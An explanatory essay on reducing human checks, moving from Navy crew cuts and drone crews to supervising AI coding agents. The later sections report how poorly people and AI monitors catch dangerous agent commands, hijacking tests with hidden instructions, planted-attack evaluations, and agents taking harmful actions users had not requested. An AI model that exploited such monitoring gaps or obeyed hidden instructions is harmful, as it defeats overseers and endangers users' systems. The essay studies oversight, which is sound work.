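A crew of 240 working 90 hours a week works about as many hours as 309 people working 70. Sailors don't get overtime pay, so the extra hours don't appear in the Navy's personnel budget. They are a shifted cost, which the sailors bear. The cuts may not account for all of the extra 20 hours, since sailors may also have worked more than the official week before 2001.

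They also lost sleep. In a 2020 survey, GAO estimated that only 14% of officers had got seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, while 67% had got five or fewer. Navy data suggest that prolonged lack of sleep can impair a sailor about as much as being drunk. However, optimal manning hardly changed the number of officers on cruisers and destroyers, so cuts in their own ranks can't explain their short nights. Officers may have been covering for missing enlisted sailors, or the demands on the ships may have been too heavy for either group. (Radiologists face a milder version of this problem when fatigue reduces their accuracy.)

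Crews got little relief in port. The Navy had assumed that a crew large enough for the work at sea could also manage the work in port, so it left port work out when it calculated crew sizes. But sailors take leave and attend courses while a ship is in port, and those who stay have to cover for them. Guard duties had also increased, and the Navy had cut staff at the shore workshops that used to help with repairs.

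Smaller crews also had less time to teach. In 2003 the Navy replaced a six-month course for new officers with training on computer discs aboard ship, which saved about $50 million a year. Leaders on the ships GAO visited said people trained by computer needed more teaching on the job, but fewer colleagues were available to provide it. The evidence on computer training is mixed, because engineering students who took a partly computer-based course remembered more in a test than those who took the old one.

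Postponed repairs took longer to cause trouble. Rodney and colleagues found that the maintenance backlog had grown mostly through low-priority jobs assigned to the ship's own crew, as one would expect if crews did the urgent work first. Vice Admiral Kevin McCoy, who ran the command that maintains the Navy's ships, explained the delay at a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *How Does the Navy Get Ready, and Where Are We Today?* (2012). He said that skimping on maintenance eventually "catches up to you", but that the effects may not show for years because designers build a lot of spare capacity into a new ship.

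A hypothetical crew that skips $10,000 of painting a year saves $40,000 over four years. If rust then causes an $80,000 repair, the net loss is $40,000, and the repair bill falls in a later year's budget, possibly under a different captain. A sixteen-month trial like the one on USS Milius would end well before the repair.

Repairs that take longer than planned also keep ships out of use. From 2011 to 2016, maintenance on cruisers and destroyers ran late in 107 of 169 cases. The Navy lost 6,603 days of operations to these delays, equivalent to having three fewer ships each year.

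### The collisions of 2017

On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. On 21 August the USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) states that crew shortages contributed to the collisions, and GAO had earlier named fatigue as a factor.

The National Transportation Safety Board put more weight on other failures. It mainly blamed the Fitzgerald's bridge team for not acting early enough to avoid the other ship, and listed the Navy's poor management of fatigue among the contributing causes. For the McCain, it mainly blamed weak oversight by the Navy, which had left the crew with too little training. New equipment had made the job harder for people who hadn't learnt to use it properly. A sailor using a touchscreen transferred the steering to another station by mistake,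 and the bridge team thought they had lost control of the ship.

The Navy's investigation found that sailors on the Fitzgerald were keeping a lookout only on the port side, while the container ship was approaching from starboard. The optimal manning policy had removed side lookouts, among other jobs, in typical conditions. This doesn't establish that the policy was why nobody was looking to starboard that night, or that a tired lookout would have prevented the collision.

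Both destroyers were based in Japan, where ships' schedules included no dedicated training periods. By June 2017, 37% of the combat and seamanship certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews there had expired. According to Defense Daily, a wider review for the Navy Secretary attributed the problems to the combined effect of many well-meaning attempts to gain short-term efficiency, rather than to any single policy or decision. Crew cuts fit that description, but so do shorter training periods and postponed repairs.

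### Other reasons for the rising costs

The Navy was also working its ships harder. It had 333 ships in 1998 and 277 in 2017, but kept about 100 deployed throughout, so each ship spent more time at sea. Some deployments grew from around six months to nine. The ships were getting older, and the Navy had doubled the number based overseas, where they cost more to run. These changes would have raised maintenance costs even with full crews.

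Maintenance costs didn't clearly rise more on the ships that lost more of their crew. Destroyers lost more than a fifth of their enlisted sailors between 2002 and 2009, while dock landing ships lost about 7%, yet their yearly maintenance costs rose by similar amounts, $9.3 million and $8.8 million. The comparison is crude because the ships differ in size and age, and the cost figures run to 2015. Still, if crew size had been the main cause, the increases would probably have differed more.

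Rodney and colleagues found that equipment failures rose as crews shrank, with a correlation of −0.87, but they had only nine observations. Two figures that both change steadily for nine years will be strongly correlated whether or not one causes the other. Rodney and colleagues also noted that the Navy was cutting shore support during those years. The Navy reduced crews on all the main classes of ship over the same few years, so there was no control group. Keeping full crews on half its destroyers would have helped by providing one, much as the Swedish screening trial kept two readers for half the women.

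Inspections give somewhat better evidence. Inspectors judged one of 59 cruisers and destroyers unfit for sustained combat operations from 2003 to 2007, and six of 26 in 2008 and 2009. GAO thought the yearly numbers were too small to indicate a trend. An increase that large would rarely happen by chance, although choosing 2008 as the dividing line after seeing the results makes it look more convincing than it is. The timing is consistent with an effect of the crew cuts, which were not fully felt until 2008 because sailors usually stayed until the end of their assignments. Crews were also getting outside help to prepare for inspections, which could have hidden earlier problems. But a later GAO review found that inspection results improved slightly from 2010 to March 2012, even as reported equipment failures increased.

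The cuts probably raised maintenance costs, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused the whole increase in the table.

### A ship designed for a small crew

Perhaps the mistake was to put small crews on ships built for large ones. In its 1999 strategy, the Navy had written that optimal manning required a ship designed around its crew, with every position filled by a fully trained sailor. The older cruisers and destroyers were not designed that way, and ships generally met only 65% to 70% of their requirements for specialist qualifications.

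The Littoral Combat Ship comes closer to a fair test. The Navy designed it from the start to operate in coastal waters with a small crew, and planned to have contractors do nearly all the maintenance. The plan was meant to reduce operating costs, but GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2021) found that it made maintenance harder to arrange. The Navy had to fly contractors around the world for routine jobs, and crews didn't learn to fix even basic faults, according to Navy Times' *Navy changing LCS maintenance and manning practices* (2023). Bainbridge's argument about lost practice applies here, except that contractors, not machines, had taken over the work. By late 2023 the Navy was planning to have sailors do nearly all the maintenance.

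Fatigue was a problem on these ships too. In 2014 GAO reported that the crew of the first ship deployed to Singapore had averaged about six hours of sleep a day, even after the Navy added ten sailors to the planned crew of 40. GAO also found that reports of serious equipment failures rose by 26 per ship between 2011 and 2021, compared with 19 for destroyers, though some increase was inevitable because the ships were nearly new in 2011. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* found in 2022 that the Navy's cost estimates were incomplete and didn't account for the change in who does the maintenance, so it is unclear whether the design saved money overall.

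This doesn't prove that better automation would have failed. The ships had unreliable machinery, and the plan mostly moved maintenance to other people without reducing it. Merchant ships operate with far smaller crews. The container ship that hit the Fitzgerald was much larger than the destroyer but had a crew of 20, compared with the destroyer's roughly 300. It only had to carry cargo, though, while a warship also needs people to operate weapons and deal with damage. After the collision, the Fitzgerald's crew had to stop the flooding to keep the ship afloat. Like Waymo's spare agents, sailors who seem unnecessary on an ordinary day may be essential in an emergency.

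A smaller crew can be enough if technology first removes some of the work. McCoy told Congress that the Navy was looking at paint that needed one coat instead of three, which would give a crew less painting to do. Cutting the crew without such a change leaves the same work to fewer people. A navy could introduce the paint, measure how many hours it saves, and only then reduce the crew.

### Drones and their ground crews

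Removing the pilot from an aircraft does not necessarily reduce the number of people needed to operate it. The US Air Force needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours and 300 for the larger Global Hawk, according to official figures that the Los Angeles Times reported in 2011. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 per mission, though this comparison somewhat favors the fighter because its missions usually last only a few hours.

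The staff for a drone patrol includes pilots, camera operators, mechanics, and analysts who study the video. Because the pilots and camera operators work in shifts on the ground, a drone can stay in the air much longer than a pilot in a cockpit could endure. This benefits the Air Force, but it also produces many more hours of video for someone to watch. In 2014, GAO reported that the Air Force was short of drone pilots and that their heavy workload left little time for training.

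The Air Force has tried having one crew control several aircraft. In the 2000s it fitted some control stations so that one pilot could fly up to four Predators, but it mostly kept a separate crew for each aircraft in combat. A crew following a target has almost no "neglect time", which is the time it can leave an aircraft unattended in the formula for how many machines one person can run. By 2024 Air Force Special Operations Command had demonstrated one crew controlling three of the larger MQ-9 Reapers at once, but this was not yet the normal way to run a combat patrol.

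Even if sharing a crew between patrols becomes routine, it removes only part of the work. Suppose 20 of the 168 people behind a Predator patrol are pilots and camera operators. If the same 20 could handle three patrols, each patrol would need about 13 fewer people, a reduction of 8%. Any larger reduction would have to come from the mechanics and analysts.

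## Software agents and the people who approve their work

A coding agent is an AI program that writes, runs and corrects software by itself. One developer can supervise several at once. The case for cutting human checks on coding agents is fairly strong. People approve nearly everything agents ask to do, and in one large test they missed most of the dangerous requests. At a company that doubled its output with AI, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes, yet the share that developers later had to undo did not rise. But the measures of harm are crude, and much of the extra code has not led to more finished software.

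### Where people can step in

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in a shop's checkout page. The agent reads the code, edits files and runs commands. Some tools ask the developer for permission before each command that could do damage. After making its changes, the agent runs automated tests and submits a pull request, a proposed change that other developers can inspect before they merge it into the shared code. If the change causes trouble later, someone can undo it and search the logs for the cause.

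These checks catch different problems. A permission request can stop a command that would delete the customer database, which a later review could not restore. Code review can find flaws in the new checkout page that the tests miss because no one thought to test for them.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. Before an agent started, the developers set limits on what it could do and often worked out a plan with it. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched the agent work, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

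The developers relied on shortcuts for much of their reviewing. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, skimmed the code, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. The programmers in the laboratory study described earlier missed most of the defects that such tests didn't cover. Some of the developers also trusted the agent most with work they knew least about. One released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month before, and said the code "looked legit".

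The developers reviewed code more carefully when more depended on it. One developer working on part of a larger system read every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Careful review was slow because developers struggled to follow code they hadn't written. If they asked the agent to fix one fault, they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents can now work for hours on a single task, so a developer who only glances at their work will miss more than these developers did.

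### Approval fatigue

Permission requests interrupt people with many small decisions, and people may eventually click "approve" without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed.

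A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect checker will approve 97% of them. To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.)

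Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command they were shown. Anthropic's auto mode, an AI program that checks commands, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People stopped only six commands that the program had let through, so using both checks would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the program's rate stayed level. This looks like the vigilance decrement, but the testers may also have reasonably concluded that the requests were always safe.

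The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people doing real work may catch more dangerous commands, but they would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match the program. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that keeps stopping to ask permission is less useful to its customers.

A rough calculation shows that approval requests can cost more than the harm they prevent. Suppose a developer's time costs $75 an hour, each request takes ten seconds to review, and one command in 10,000 is dangerous. If reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, they have to read about 73,500 requests to stop one. That takes 204 hours and costs about $15,300, which could easily be worth spending to prevent the deletion of a customer database but not the loss of an afternoon's work.

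Anthropic found a similar difference in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved commands by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. If the program blocks three commands in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the user has to approve commands by hand again. Users can still supervise an agent without approving each command. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study, in which experienced users let the agent do more without approval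 but also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual.

### A company that doubled its output

Code review has changed in a similar way. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

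The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They attribute an increase of about 50% to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase came from changes that affected everyone at once, which may also include AI. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra pull requests didn't come just from splitting work into smaller pieces.

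The company's pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by assigning reviews to software.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
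| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with a written human comment still rose by about two-thirds because the total tripled. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving pull requests without commenting.

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. If the reviews that disappeared had been catching many serious faults, reverts should have increased. The lack of an increase suggests that many of those reviews had caught little, or that the AI reviewers caught the same faults.

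However, counting reverts misses many problems. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause a revert. Review also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works. If fewer people learn that, later exceptions may take longer to fix, which was Bainbridge's worry about operators who no longer ran the plant. Ten months is too short a time to see most of these costs, since it took years for the work left undone by the Navy's smaller crews to show up in its maintenance bills.

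The company's spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 a month per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. A count of pull requests leaves out this cost of the extra output.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in AI projects on GitHub, people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who submits the code than with the AI. For contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but even in early 2024, before agents were in use, only about half of their changes got a human review.

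*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most of the open-source changes it examined that people had made with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although a newcomer's change would normally seem to deserve more checking. The pattern was reversed for purely human work.

### More code than finished software

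The figures from He and colleagues stop when a change is merged. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. This kept people who might have been using AI privately out of the comparison group.

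Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. The researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone because, as Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity*, those agents can't release software directly. It is fairer to compare 140% more commits with 30% more releases, which is still a large gap.

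Demirer and colleagues argue that the human work done after code is written limits the gains from AI. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. As a simplified example, suppose finished software depends equally on code and human work, with that elasticity. Multiplying the code by 2.8 while human work stays the same raises output by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by just 26%. With 2.8 times the code and twice the human work, output would rise by 127%.

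Besides code review, the human work in software includes testing, polishing and deciding what people want. The study doesn't separate the effect of review from the rest, so it doesn't show that removing review would release all the missing software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months did not, and more apps failed to find even a modest audience. A company gains little by dropping review to publish such apps faster.

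He and colleagues give better evidence that review itself can be a bottleneck. Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. Handing reviews to software helped the company keep merging, but the amount of merged code doesn't show whether its customers got twice as much useful software.

### Tired reviewers

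AI-written code also shifts work onto other people. Scientific American reports that engineers can end up helping co-workers finish software that AI left incomplete. Some open-source projects have received more low-quality submissions made with AI, which take up their main developers' time.

Supervising several tools is also tiring. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers, published in Harvard Business Review in March 2026, about 14% of those who used AI reported mental fatigue from using or overseeing more of it than they could handle. Workers whose AI use needed a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than those whose use needed little. Reported productivity rose with the number of tools up to three, but was lower among people using four or more. These are self-reports from a single point in time, and people with demanding jobs may both use more AI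 and be more tired anyway.

If fatigue makes supervisors catch a smaller share of agents' mistakes, an organisation can't keep assigning more agents to each supervisor and expect the same protection. The added fatigue won't appear in its wage bill, though it may eventually increase sick leave and turnover.

### Paying people to look for rare errors

Even rested, skilled reviewers may prefer to do less work, and Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school have argued that motivating them becomes harder as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. It may be the best economic reason to cut human review, because it applies even to checks that would be worth their cost.

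Return to the firm that pays people $2 per invoice to check its software. The firm can't see whether someone really looked at an invoice, so it pays a bonus whenever the final result is correct. A worker who approves everything without looking will still be right 99% of the time if the software is wrong 1% of the time. Checking raises the chance of getting the bonus only when there is an error and the worker catches it. The effort is therefore worthwhile for the worker only if:

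*bonus ≥ cost of effort ÷ (error rate × catch rate)*

If 1% of invoices are wrong, and checking costs the worker $2 worth of effort and catches every error, the bonus has to be at least $200 per invoice. If the software improves so that only 0.1% are wrong, the minimum bonus rises to $2,000. The firm pays the bonus on every correct invoice, not just the few where the worker found an error. At the 1% error rate, if each uncaught error costs $250, checking prevents an average of $2.50 in losses per invoice for $2 of effort. That makes checking worthwhile, but no sensible firm would pay a $200 bonus per invoice to get it.

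Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. For simple bonuses like this one, the payment has to rise at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate, which matches the formula. Random audits don't help if they only measure whether results are correct. If the firm audits one invoice in ten and pays the bonus only on those, the bonus has to be ten times as large. The firm saves on auditing but still pays an average of $200 per invoice.

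The payment also grows without limit under more complicated rules based only on accuracy, though the minimum payment that Yin and colleagues derive for these rules rises much more slowly. For example, the firm could pay one bonus for every batch of 100 invoices without a single error. At a 1% error rate, a worker who doesn't check has about a 37% chance of a perfect batch. A bonus of about $316, or just over $3 per invoice, is then enough to make checking worthwhile. But if the error rate falls to 0.1%, an unchecked batch is perfect about 90% of the time, and the bonus has to rise to about $2,100. A worker who checks but accidentally misses one error would also lose the whole bonus.

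Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors. For a small, random share of items, the firm shows the worker a wrong AI answer and pays a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of invoices have planted errors and the worker can't tell which, a bonus of $40 for each one caught makes checking worthwhile. The bonus averages $2 per invoice, the same as the cost of the effort, and this average doesn't increase as the software gets better.

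| AI error rate | Bonus for each correct invoice | Bonus for a perfect batch of 100 | Bonus for each planted error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | $3.16 | $2 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $21 | $2 |

The table shows the average payment per invoice, assuming that workers who check catch every error. It leaves out the cost of creating planted errors, which have to resemble real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing its past mistakes. Planted errors are harder to use in software development, because a realistic fault takes skill to write and someone has to make sure it never reaches customers.

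The paradox also depends on Yin and colleagues' assumption that payments can't fall below zero, which means the firm can't punish people. If the firm could fine a worker $200 for each missed error, a wage of $2 per invoice would be enough, since someone who never checked would lose $2 per invoice in fines on average. Few people would accept such a contract. But a salaried developer whose name is on a bad approval may lose a promotion or a job, which works like a fine, and many developers also care about their code. The $200 is a poor estimate of what a software company has to pay. It fits better when anonymous contractors check items one at a time.

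Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research lists three ways a firm might respond. It might delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. A checker who finds an error every hour has more reason to keep looking than one who finds an error every month.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide how much to delegate to AI and how hard to check its output. In the model, a very small difference in checking ability can make even a perfectly rational worker switch from checking the output to accepting it unchecked. An organisation's average catch rate could therefore hide a few people who check carefully and many who don't check at all.

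In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) argue that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Suppose a careless worker still produces good output 80% of the time, and the extra effort of being careful is equivalent to losing $2. In their model, the firm must pay at least $10 for good output to make care worthwhile for the worker. If AI raises the $2 difference to $3, the firm must pay at least $15. The firm may instead offer a worse job at lower pay and accept careless work, even when careful work would create more value overall.

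### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

An organisation can increase the share of errors in what its reviewers see by sending them only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose the riskiest 5% of the invoices contain half of the errors. About 10% of those invoices are then wrong, so the bonus for a correct result falls from $200 to $20. That averages $1 per invoice across all the invoices. The firm would have to accept the other half of the errors, and it needs an AI that can identify which of its results might be wrong.

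AI systems differ a lot in this respect. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. The researchers looked for the cheapest rule for sending answers to a clinician that would make at least 76% of the final answers correct, then tested that rule on cases they had set aside.

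OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the answers right by itself, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach the target, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review for only 29.6%. For 10,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews, which would cost $19,200 at an illustrative $20 each. A hospital that compared only accuracy would probably treat the two systems as equal.

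Such a gap can arise even when two systems are equally accurate. Suppose each gets 275 of 1,000 cases wrong, and clinicians review the 300 cases in which each system is least confident. If those 300 include 200 of the first system's errors but only 100 of the second's, clinicians find twice as many errors with the first system for the same amount of work.

The READY figures assume that the reviewing clinicians are right 90% of the time, far above most measured catch rates for AI errors. In the example, reviewers would correct 180 of the 200 errors at a 90% catch rate, but only 78 at the 39% rate of the programmers in the laboratory study. A target of 76% also leaves nearly a quarter of the answers wrong, which many hospitals would find unacceptable. The test covered clinical audits, so it doesn't show how much review any system would need when it writes code.

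### AI reviewers

If people are expensive to motivate and get worse at reviewing after fifty requests, another AI is an obvious substitute. An AI reviewer needs no bonus, so the contracting paradox doesn't apply. It can also read everything, including long records of an agent's work that a person would only skim.

Those records often contain the evidence needed to catch a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues concluded that an independent AI judge reading this evidence could have addressed most of the failures.

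Catching an error early would be valuable, because an agent that goes wrong 18% of the way through a task may waste the other 82%. But Wang and colleagues didn't run such a judge. They studied only failures, so their results don't show how often it would raise false alarms about work that was going well. An AI model also did the classifying, and a person might have done it differently.

False alarms do less harm with agents than in breast screening. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. When blocked, the agent usually tries a safer approach, so a person seldom has to step in.

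Missed errors are the bigger concern. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real work at Anthropic, compared with 11% in the later experiment with testers. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not mean that it can delete the work's history. The user could clear this up in a few seconds, so it makes sense to save permission requests for cases like this instead of using them for every command.

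People may not catch many of the errors that AI misses. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught six of them, or 5%. That is well below their 13.6% catch rate for all the commands, which suggests that the ones auto mode missed were also harder for people to catch. An organisation that estimates its remaining risk by multiplying the two miss rates will therefore underestimate it.

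Two AI reviewers can also share weaknesses, especially if they use the same underlying model. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two different agents the same task and was more confident when they agreed. That is reasonable if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but their agreement is weak evidence if both learned the same one. As with Meta's moderation software, one fault in a widely used reviewer could let through thousands of similar errors.

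Organisations can test AI reviewers with planted errors, as Yin and colleagues propose for people. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to test whether auto mode would detect them. Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Results also differ between products. In a test Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while about 6% succeeded against an OpenAI model with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of that reviewer, which could change the result.

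Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems customers rely on. This needn't use up much of the saving. If 2% of a developer's 44 pull requests a month affect payments or customer data, and each of those gets an hour of careful human review at $75, the review costs about $66 a month per developer, less than a tenth of what the company with the doubled output was spending on Claude Code.
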